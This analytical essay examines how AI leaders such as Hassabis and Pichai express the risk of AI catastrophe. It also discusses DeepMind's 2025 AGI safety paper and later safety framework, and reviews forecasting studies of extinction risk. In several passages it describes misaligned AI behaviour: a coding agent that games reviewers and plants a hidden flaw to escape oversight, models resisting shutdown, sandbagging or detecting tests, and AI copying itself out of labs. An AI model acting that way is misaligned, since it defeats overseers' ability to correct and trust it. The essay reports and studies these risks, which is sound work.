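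The last part of the argument, that nobody can claim the risk is zero, seems correct. Zero is a precise estimate, and to justify it someone would have to show that no AI system could ever escape human control or help a person kill on a huge scale. Nobody can show that without knowing what the systems will be able to do. In the calculation above, the total reaches zero only if one of the three steps is impossible. The same reasoning counts against people who are certain of doom, since they would have to know that control is bound to fail.

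Critics reply that a wide range could express this uncertainty without false precision, and Hassabis does give a range of years for when AGI will arrive. His argument does not depend on the risk being small, because someone who feared a 70 percent chance of catastrophe could refuse to give a number for the same reasons.

### From "non-zero" to "non-negligible"

"Non-zero" conveys very little, because a chance of one in a billion is also above zero. Journalists use the phrase for much larger risks too. In September 2026 Axios reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. The researchers were from Anthropic, where Hubinger had put that chance above 10 percent in the same week.

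"Non-negligible" is a stronger claim because it means the risk is large enough to affect what people should do. How large that is depends on what is at stake. Most people would ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of rain on a picnic, but few would board a plane with the same chance of crashing. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. One person might reasonably call a risk of 0.01 percent non-negligible, while another might reserve the word for 5 percent. Hassabis has never said how large a risk must be for him to use it.

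Hassabis told Fridman that the risk was *definitely* non-zero and *probably* non-negligible, so he leaves open that it may turn out to be too small to worry about. This fits his comment that control may prove easier than researchers expected.

Not knowing what AI will do rules out a zero probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the risk is large enough to matter. People rightly ignore many remote possibilities they know little about. To support "probably non-negligible", Hassabis needs positive reasons to think that something could go badly wrong. He gives some when interviewers ask him what he is afraid of.

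Hassabis's wording shows no clear trend. He said "non-negligible" only in July 2025, and apparently said just "non-zero" both before and after that. But he had already gone further in 2023, when he signed a statement calling the prevention of the risk a global priority, which implies that the risk is not negligible. Explaining why he signed, he said he suspected the risk was significant, though he thought things would go all right if people had time to do the work properly. Someone who heard only "non-zero" in December 2025 would have underestimated his concern.

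### Bad actors and autonomous systems

Fridman then asked whether Hassabis worried more about people abusing AI or about AGI itself. Hassabis answered that the two dangers operate over different timescales and are "equally important to address". He had drawn the same distinction in 2024 on Google DeepMind's podcast, where he said the two problems need different solutions.

Hassabis calls people who would abuse AI "bad actors", and he includes both individuals and rogue states. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a system that helps a biologist design a medicine may also help someone design a weapon. He generally favours open science, and DeepMind gave researchers free use of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. But he told Fridman that he had not heard a clear solution for giving good actors full access to powerful systems while keeping bad actors out.

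Releasing a model for anyone to download makes the problem harder because the company can't get the copies back. Hassabis compared it to a one-way door, according to the *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the Podcast* notes. If a company instead runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off access when it discovers that someone is misusing it.

In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that cyberattacks on energy or water infrastructure were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. Axios listed these attacks under "catastrophic outcomes", but p(doom) usually refers to a worse catastrophe. A city could lose power and water for weeks, with many deaths, without any threat to humanity's survival. We can therefore infer little about the chance of extinction from his confidence about cyberattacks.

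The danger from autonomous systems is further off. Hassabis expects AI to become more "agentic", meaning better at pursuing goals over many steps without a person directing each one. He asked how developers could keep such systems within their guardrails and under human control as the systems approach AGI.

In 2024, Hassabis said that deception was the most important dangerous ability to test for, because a system that can deceive its testers makes all their other results unreliable. For example, if a model refuses to help make a pathogen during a test, the result is reassuring only if the model would also refuse when it detected no sign of a test. In a February 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that researchers did not have good enough tests for deception, or for whether a system could copy its own code out of the laboratory.

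Hassabis also discussed how to contain an AI system if the tests failed. Developers can run a system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what it can affect. He thought sandboxes and ordinary security would be good enough for intermediate systems but would not contain an AGI smarter than its makers. He said nobody yet knew how to contain one, and hoped people would have better ideas by the time they needed them, possibly with help from other AI systems.

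If the head of a leading laboratory knows of no clear way to keep powerful models from bad actors and no way to contain a superhuman system, he has good reason to call the risk "non-negligible." He still can't put a number on it, because he can't say how likely anyone is to solve either problem in time.

The two dangers are also connected. Hassabis suggested to Fridman that AI could give early warning of someone preparing a biological or nuclear attack, but said this would help only if the monitoring AI was itself reliable. Failure to control AI would therefore also weaken a defence against misuse. Anyone who treated the two risks as independent when adding them up would miss this.

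Hassabis has not said which of the two is more likely to cause extinction. "Equally important to address" is about how much effort each deserves, and a smaller risk can deserve as much as a larger one if it is more urgent or fewer people are working on it. Fridman said he tended to worry more about the humans.

### Pichai's answer

A month before Hassabis's interview, Fridman had asked Sundar Pichai the same question, but explicitly about AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman described p(doom) as the probability that AGI, and then a superintelligence that grows out of it, would destroy all of human civilisation. He said his own estimate was about 10 percent and asked for Pichai's.

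Pichai did not give a number either, but he didn't object to the idea of one. He said the subject came up now and then in conversation in Google's kitchens. He said organisations can achieve almost anything if everyone in them works towards the same goal, but it is very hard to organise all of humanity in that way. If p(doom) were really high, though, he argued that everyone would at some point share an interest in reducing it, and so people would make more progress against it. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

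The transcript gives two versions of his conclusion. In the main part, he says he is optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios and thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but has a lot of faith that humanity will rise to meet the moment. The podcast opens with a clip of the same passage, and there the transcriber's wording reads almost like a denial: "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

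Pichai most likely broke off after "that doesn't mean" and started a new sentence with "I think". He went on, "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and the "but" makes much more sense if he had just called the risk high. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025), published three days after the interview, also reported that he acknowledged a high underlying risk.

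Pichai was distinguishing the underlying risk from the risk that remains after people respond, much as Mira gave a higher estimate without safety research than with it. He could be worried about the first and relaxed about the second. To use invented numbers again, if the underlying risk is 40 percent and humanity has a 90 percent chance of dealing with it, the remaining risk is 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 percent.

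The self-modulating part adds that how well people respond depends on the size of the danger. Suppose an underlying risk of only 10 percent seemed remote to people, so they had just a 30 percent chance of dealing with it. The remaining risk would be 0.10 × 0.70, or 7 percent. In this example the more dangerous technology ends up safer, which is perhaps the irony Pichai had in mind.

Hassabis has not said which of these quantities his "non-negligible" describes. In his comment about signing the 2023 statement, he described a significant risk that people can probably manage if they have enough time, much as Pichai did in his answer. The two men's views may therefore be closer than "pretty high" and "non-negligible" suggest.

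Hassabis and Pichai also agree that AI may reduce other threats. Fridman suggested to Pichai that people should compare p(doom) with AI to p(doom) without it, since humans could destroy themselves in many other ways, and Pichai agreed. Hassabis told Fridman in July that he would be really worried for humanity, given problems such as climate change and limited resources, if he did not know that something like AI was coming. Someone who accepts this could believe that AI creates a serious risk of extinction and still think that humanity is more likely to survive with it. Neither man estimated the risk without AI, so they have not shown that AI lowers the overall risk.

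They differ over what people can know. Pichai's mechanism works only if people realise that the risk is high while they can still do something about it. If Hassabis is right that nobody can tell how large the risk is, people may never get a clear enough signal to unite around, and those who see no danger can always point to an expert who agrees with them. A system that went from harmless to uncontrollable within weeks would also leave humanity little time to organise. Ibrahim's examples are discouraging too. Many governments were badly prepared for the pandemic even though scientists had warned of one for years, and she says businesses did not talk enough about the risks of social media while building it.

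## The 2025 safety paper on permanent harm to humanity

On 2 April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper on how to stop AGI from doing very serious harm. Journalists picked out the phrase "permanently destroy humanity". The paper explains how the company plans for this danger without having measured its probability.

### The authors and the company

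Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the company, is the first author. Legg and Krakovna are co-authors, and both have estimated the probability of catastrophe elsewhere, but the paper contains no estimate.

Like Dragan and colleagues, Google (2025) presented the paper as the company's views, in a notice on its main blog the next day. Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that a Google spokesperson also called it "our position paper". The position is mostly about how to reduce the danger, not how large it is. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and describe it as a roadmap with many unsolved research problems.

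Seven weeks before the paper came out, Pichai told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). His more cheerful message is compatible with the paper, because Shah and colleagues also believe that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks, provided that developers take suitable precautions.

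### Reading the disputed passage

Shah and colleagues define a severe harm as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They deliberately leave the exact threshold open but give an example on each side. A fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below it, because human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time. Existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" are clear examples of severe harm. Shah and colleagues think society should judge the cases in between by how much risk it will tolerate. They say of AGI, "we expect that it too could pose potential risk of severe harm."

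These sentences don't say that AGI could destroy humanity. They give the destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm, and they say that AGI could cause severe harm. Both statements could be true even if AGI could cause only other kinds of severe harm.

The passage implies that existential catastrophe from AGI is at most as likely as severe harm from AGI, since every existential catastrophe is also a severe harm. This sets only an upper limit, so a reader who thought AGI had a 10 percent chance of causing severe harm could put the chance of existential catastrophe anywhere from zero to 10 percent. The paper doesn't give a probability of severe harm either, and the words "expect", "could", "potential" and "risk" are consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

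Even "permanently destroy humanity" need not mean extinction, because the authors cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "existential risk" in the broader sense.

About thirty-five pages later, the authors give better evidence that they take existential catastrophe from AI seriously. They describe how training could produce a system that seeks power and "deliberately disempowers humanity", and they say this is the risk that concerns them most. If people never regained control, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

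Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain and find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, but they do not predict a date. Fortune wrote in its headline that the paper "predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030" and warns of existential threats. The paper's standard for such AI, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, is also much higher than "human skills" suggests.

The headline combines the paper's example of severe harm with its later sentence about AGI. Nolan makes the same connection in her opening line, but she includes the word "plausibly," which the headline omits, and later quotes most of the passage. She also notes that the paper does not specify how AGI might cause extinction. A more accurate headline would have said that DeepMind thinks AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do severe harm, perhaps by taking control away from people.

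### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues group risks by what a developer could do about them rather than by their possible outcomes, so the paper has no chapter on extinction. The groups differ mainly in who, if anyone, means to cause the harm.

| Area | Who means to cause harm | Example | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
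| Misalignment | The AI system | An assistant asked to book cinema tickets hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken | Yes |
| Mistakes | Nobody | An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut | No |
| Structural risks | Nobody | AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions until people have gradually lost control | No |

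The cinema example comes from Dragan and colleagues, and the other examples come from the paper. The areas can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might persuade a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory.

The paper also gives an example of how misalignment could become dangerous. Developers train a system to write code and reward it whenever one of its changes goes live. They want good code, but the system learns to aim for getting its changes accepted, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. As the developers come to trust it, they give it more permissions and check its work less. It then submits a change with a hidden weakness that lets it release later code without any review.

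The authors call this deceptive alignment, because the system behaves well under supervision while pursuing a different long-term goal. They think it needs three ingredients:

- **Specification gaming:** the developers' reward or training data is flawed, so the system does better by exploiting the flaw.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations.
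- **Planning:** the system becomes able to work out how to achieve its goals in situations it hasn't met before.

Shah and colleagues come closest to giving a probability when they rate how likely these ingredients are. They think planning is very likely to develop as systems improve, and they describe specification gaming as very common and hard to avoid. They are least sure whether goal misgeneralization will produce harmful long-term goals, and rate that anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. By then, researchers had seen systems learn the wrong goal, but not a long-term one.

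Invented numbers can illustrate how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose planning has a 95 percent chance of developing, a flawed specification then has a 90 percent chance of rewarding a bad goal, and the system then has a chance of between 2 and 40 percent of acquiring a harmful long-term goal.

Low end: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.02 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percent

High end: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 0.34, or 34 percent

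The result varies twentyfold even though two of the three inputs are fixed. It is also only the chance that a deceptive system exists. The chance of severe harm would be lower, because developers might detect or contain the system.

The paper says severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because engineers already know how to prevent accidents through testing and staged introduction, and a single mistake rarely does enough damage to harm humanity. It allows for exceptions in warfare, where competition might push armies to use unreliable systems, and in science. For example, an AI system might have developed "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, without realising how dangerous they could be. Human scientists have already warned about that technology.

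The paper leaves out structural risks for a different reason. A developer can't solve them alone, because they may require new laws or institutions. This is a large omission from a paper about permanent harm, since a slow loss of human control could be just as permanent as a sudden one.

The paper also defers work on the new risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Under its plan, earlier AI systems that are already aligned are expected to do much of the work of making their successors safe. This may be reasonable, but many arguments that AI could cause human extinction are about superintelligence, so the plan covers only some of the routes to the outcome that made the headlines.

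### Assumptions about AI progress

Shah and colleagues use five assumptions about AI progress to decide which dangers to plan for now. The first is that developers will keep using today's general approach, in which systems learn from large amounts of data using large amounts of computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with twofold a year for mobile phone adoption at its fastest. The paper cites an analysis which found that a training run in 2030 could feasibly use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did.

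The paper also assumes that AI will not stop improving at the human level. In chess, AI is already far better than people. The best program in 2024 had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected score of 98.8 percent. The paper finds no principled reason why AI would stop improving once it matched the best people, and concludes that human supervisors will eventually need help from AI to judge what other AI systems are doing.

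"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" makes a deliberately loose assumption about when AGI will arrive. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The paper also cites a review of 95 older predictions, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked much like those of non-experts. Given this record, the paper does not rule out AGI by 2030, and it concentrates on safety measures that developers could apply at short notice.

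"Plausible by 2030" is consistent with Legg's estimate of a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, because it is a weaker claim about a more capable system.

#### When AI speeds up AI research

The fourth assumption is that AI could plausibly speed up its own development. The authors use a standard model from economics in which software improves at a rate that depends on research effort and on how good the software already is:

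Growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software and I is the amount of research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and θ is a constant. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so I equals c × A, where c is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into the model gives:

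Growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the ratio λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress keeps speeding up. If it is below 1, each improvement makes the next one slower.

For computer chess, which has the best data, the authors cite an estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data suggest a slowdown but do not rule out acceleration. In the other fields studied, the middle estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it overstates the speed of progress, although its assumption that nobody builds more chips has the opposite effect. The authors claim only that acceleration is "plausible", and this evidence is enough to support that.

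#### Why sudden jumps would be a problem

The last assumption is that AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. This still allows for runaway progress, because the assumption is about improvement relative to those inputs, not relative to time. If automated researchers did three years of research in three months, for example, the improvement per unit of effort would be no larger, but people would have only three months to notice a problem.

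The authors rely heavily on the assumption that progress will be smooth because it lets them postpone dealing with risks from much more capable systems. They found few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent accuracy on a task in one step, and those steps involved about ten times as much computation. They also acknowledge that a single leap from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen. If progress is less smooth than they think, the plan could fail in the cases where the harm would be greatest.

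### Acting before the evidence is in

For most new technologies, Shah and colleagues prefer to "observe and mitigate", which means introducing the technology in stages, watching for harm and tightening the rules where it appears. They do not want precautions against every conceivable risk. They point out that early regulation can backfire, and that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

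This approach fails when the first incident could be permanent, because there may be nobody left to learn from it. The paper compares AGI to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this by setting off a bomb, so they used theoretical calculations to rule it out.

The comparison supports acting early, but the problem is much harder with AI. The physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to do the calculation. Shah and colleagues say the science of deep learning offers no such guarantee, and they are unsure whether anyone could develop a theory that would. They therefore face what they call an evidence dilemma, in which they may act too late if they wait for clear evidence but may choose useless or harmful measures if they act now.

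As a compromise, the paper plans for dangers that could come from foreseeable abilities and postpones the rest until there is more evidence. Work can therefore begin without an estimate of how likely the harm is. For example, a developer worried that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon doesn't have to estimate how many amateurs will try. It can test whether the model gives useful help, and add protection if it does. The paper's safeguards are mainly ways of keeping dangerous abilities from bad actors, training systems to pursue the goals their developers intended, and monitoring and restricting those systems in case the training fails.

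The developer again needs a probability when deciding whether the protection is good enough. The authors want a written argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is tolerably low. They say that testers can measure how hard it is to get round a safeguard, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research. For example, if an attack takes an expert a week, the developer still has to judge how many experts would spend that week and what they would do afterwards.

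Dragan and colleagues offer a simpler principle, that with any technology this powerful "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented." This explains why the company might act without knowing the probability of catastrophe, but nobody could follow it literally. Almost any useful system could do some harm, and the only sure way to prevent harm from AGI is not to build it. Shah and colleagues reject that option because it would mean giving up the benefits, and they want careful cost-benefit analysis where a safeguard would limit those benefits.

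A cost-benefit analysis needs some idea of the size of the risk. For the benefits, the paper cites an estimate that raising living standards across the world to a respectable level for a developed country would be worth about $13,500 trillion. It also quotes other people's probabilities for the arrival of AGI and for explosive technological progress. It gives no probability for severe harm, so readers can't check its conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risks.

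### Critics and admirers

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the non-profit AI Now Institute, objected that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". The Google spokesperson replied to Nolan that the approach could work with more than one definition and that a strict definition was not central to the argument.

This is a good answer for the safeguards. Shah and colleagues write that different harms depend on different abilities, so they don't expect all the dangers to appear at one level of capability. A tester can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack without deciding whether it is an AGI. But Khlaaf's objection still applies to the date. People would have to agree on what counts as AGI before they could say whether it arrived by 2030, and the paper's phrase "a wide range of non-physical tasks" leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

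Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, had argued that AI built on large language models could not match human intelligence in every domain. He pointed to common sense and to people's ability to learn from a few examples. Shah and colleagues answer this kind of doubt by saying that if today's methods stall before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will matter less, but there will also be less danger. They describe this as failing "relatively gracefully". It would be a bigger problem for them if a completely different method replaced today's, because many of their plans would no longer apply.

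The paper reports the views of some economists who doubt that AI will produce runaway growth. William Nordhaus thought any such acceleration was probably a century or more away, and Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.9 percent to American output over ten years. The paper contrasts these forecasts with models in which growth becomes explosive once machines can replace human labour. It doesn't claim to settle the disagreement, but argues that developers should prepare for rapid self-improvement while it is still uncertain, because they would have very little time once it began. This is persuasive for precautions that take little money or effort, but the case for more demanding ones depends heavily on whether the chance of rapid self-improvement is 1 percent or 30 percent.

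Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, had the opposite worry. He told Nolan that the company was making an admirable effort but that much more was needed, because AI could soon improve itself far beyond human ability and people were much closer to building such systems than to controlling them. The paper is partly consistent with this view. It calls misalignment an open problem and says it might be fairly easy, or impossible, to solve for superhuman systems. It differs from Aguirre mainly in its view that research on today's methods can keep up. Legg took a similar middle position, telling Axios that there was no single fix but that it was wrong to think "there's nothing you can do".

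Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, praised DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment. In issue 407 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he asked readers to imagine that Ford had published a paper on the "car as an adversary". When pressed, Ford would say it couldn't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and that this was a long-term research challenge. A customer who went to Chrysler instead would learn that its trucks had the same problem. Clark was perplexed that AI companies could say such things about their products and attract so little attention.

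The comparison shows why an unquantified warning is hard to interpret. Most people would stop buying Fords after a warning like that without asking for a percentage, because they know carmakers can build cars that don't choose to attack anyone. Nobody has shown that AGI can be built that way. Clark found nothing very surprising in the safeguards, and compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, which a developer stacks in the hope that the holes don't line up. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also gave Google credit for writing down and sharing its plan.

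### What DeepMind has changed since

DeepMind does not seem to have added a probability of severe harm to its position since April 2025, but it has changed its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it applies to its own models. By mid-2026 it listed four versions of the framework, two of which came after the paper.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0 of the framework in September 2025. This version covers models that people could use to manipulate beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' attempts to direct, change or shut them down. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the second risk. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. This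 fits the concern about self-improvement in the safety paper, since a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before it is released to the public.

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier of "significant but not severe" harm. The 2025 paper had left everything below its high threshold to other policies, so the company now watches for warning signs earlier. A model would fall into the new tier, for example, if it were good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Shah and colleagues were most concerned about a deceptive system, yet the framework places this model below severe harm. The company presumably thinks such a model could do only limited damage until it was also very good at AI research, because misalignment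 may reach a severe scale at that higher level, according to the framework.

The framework builds on the 2025 paper, referring readers to it for examples of safeguards, but does not fill the paper's main gaps. The framework never mentions extinction, and its glossary has no entry for "severe harm". Several of its thresholds refer to additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but Google gives no figure for either. The company says its assessments will often involve some subjective judgement.

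When the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, its rules allow it to consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker protection. If they do, its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single product, but if every company used it, the total risk could stay high while each judged its own contribution acceptable.

In 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully help bad actors cause severe harm. The company has since had to apply its rules to much more powerful models. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google said on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),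 published in October, describes how the model was assessed under the framework, including whether it could detect that it was being tested and whether it had deliberately underperformed.

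## Does a number say more than "non-negligible"?

Hassabis gives no number because he thinks it would imply more precision than anyone has. But "non-negligible" also implies that the probability is above some threshold, which he hasn't stated. Legg's range of 5 to 50 percent isn't very precise either, since the top is ten times the bottom. Each answer's practical value depends on how much it helps someone make a decision.

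### Buying a safeguard

Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of AI catastrophe, whatever that risk is. The safeguard costs $10 billion, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $10 trillion, which is far too little for extinction but keeps the arithmetic simple. The safeguard is worth buying if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

0.1 × risk × $10 trillion > $10 billion

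This is true whenever the risk is above 1 percent.

A government that accepts Legg's range as the overall risk should buy the safeguard. The expected benefit is $50 billion at 5 percent and $500 billion at 50 percent, so the government doesn't need to settle on a midpoint. But if Legg's figures apply only once someone has built a bad AI, the overall risk could be below 1 percent, as it was at the low end of the earlier illustration.

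Ibrahim's "not zero" doesn't help here, and Hassabis's "non-negligible" helps only if the government knows his threshold. The table also shows that if the same safeguard costs $200 billion, the risk has to be above 20 percent to justify it.

| What the government knows about the risk | Safeguard costs $10 billion | Safeguard costs $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 percent | Buy | Can't tell |
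| Non-zero | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Non-negligible, threshold unknown | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Non-negligible, meaning above 2 percent | Buy | Can't tell |
| Non-negligible, meaning above 0.01 percent | Can't tell | Can't tell |

At the higher price, Legg's range doesn't settle whether the government should buy, because the break-even probability, 20 percent, falls inside it. The decision would depend on which midpoint the government used, since the purchase would be justified at the arithmetic mean of his figures, 27.5 percent, but not at the geometric mean, 15.8 percent.

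Hassabis also said "probably" non-negligible, which weakens the claim a little further. Suppose his threshold for "non-negligible" is 2 percent and "probably" means he is 60 percent sure that the risk is above it. Even if the risk is otherwise zero, the overall probability is at least 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 percent, and the government should still buy the cheaper safeguard. With a threshold of 1 percent, the minimum falls to 0.6 percent.

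Hassabis could state a threshold for "non-negligible" without knowing anything more about AI, because the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and what people should give up to avoid it, not on how capable AI will become. His objection to false precision is therefore no reason to leave the term undefined. Since the threshold can vary with the decision, he would also need to say which decision he has in mind. A risk too small to justify halting AI research might still justify paying for more safety tests.

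### How people read words and numbers

People often agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different things by it. In 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all approved the sentence.

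The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from the UN climate panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the panel meant. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance above 90 percent and "very unlikely" for one below 10 percent, but participants tended to choose figures closer to 50 percent. Their estimates matched the panel's meaning better when the sentences gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

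The climate panel publishes definitions of its phrases. Nobody has published one for "non-negligible", so people probably disagree even more about what it means. Budescu's results also suggest a compromise Hassabis could accept, which is to keep the phrase and add a wide range of probabilities.

Numbers cause misunderstandings too. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts are turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

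That may well be how many officials use the numbers. But because Khan gave a number, her critics could see exactly where they disagreed with her. If she had only called herself an optimist, they would probably have assumed she thought the risk was tiny.

A more serious problem is that many people may not have a stable number to report. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. People may think of numbers from 1 to 99 when asked for a percentage, and of lotteries when asked for odds.

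The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict rare and distant events, ran that survey. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably weaker among experts and practised forecasters. Another reader pointed out that even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the experts' estimates a great deal. Their answers would then depend partly on how the question was asked.

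### The 2022 tournament and its follow-ups

The institute's main attempt to get careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. As Hadshar described in a post written with the institute, they worked through four stages, first making forecasts alone and later discussing them in teams that mixed the two groups. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say, since it couldn't wait until 2100 to check the answers.

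The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters from almost zero to 1 percent.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

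The experts' figures may be higher because of who took part. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who found the subject far-fetched may have been more likely to leave.

#### Checking the short-term forecasts

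The tournament included many questions about nearer events, so the Forecasting Research Institute could later check whether the more worried or the less worried participants forecast better. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

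Over all 38 questions, which included subjects such as green hydrogen and carbon capture, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on existential risk. These results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction, and the forecasters' records so far are little help in choosing between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

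#### Finding out where people disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups spent many hours on each other's arguments and still did not converge.

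Their numbers showed that much of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of disasters that included AI killing half of humanity, the worried group put the probability at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. People who heard the sceptics call the risk "negligible" would probably not have guessed this.

The numbers also made it possible to ask what would change people's minds. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from roughly 0.1 percent to 1 percent if an independent evaluator found by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They thought this finding was very unlikely. Hassabis has not said what evidence would lead him to use a stronger term than "non-negligible", and a change in his view would be hard to notice.

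### Newer estimates and the people who made them

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to survey experts and superforecasters, and it now asks separately about slow and rapid AI progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026 on whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

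The same survey asked about disasters that people could live through and learn from. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Superforecasters were usually less worried than experts but were slightly more worried here, so general pessimism about AI doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups.

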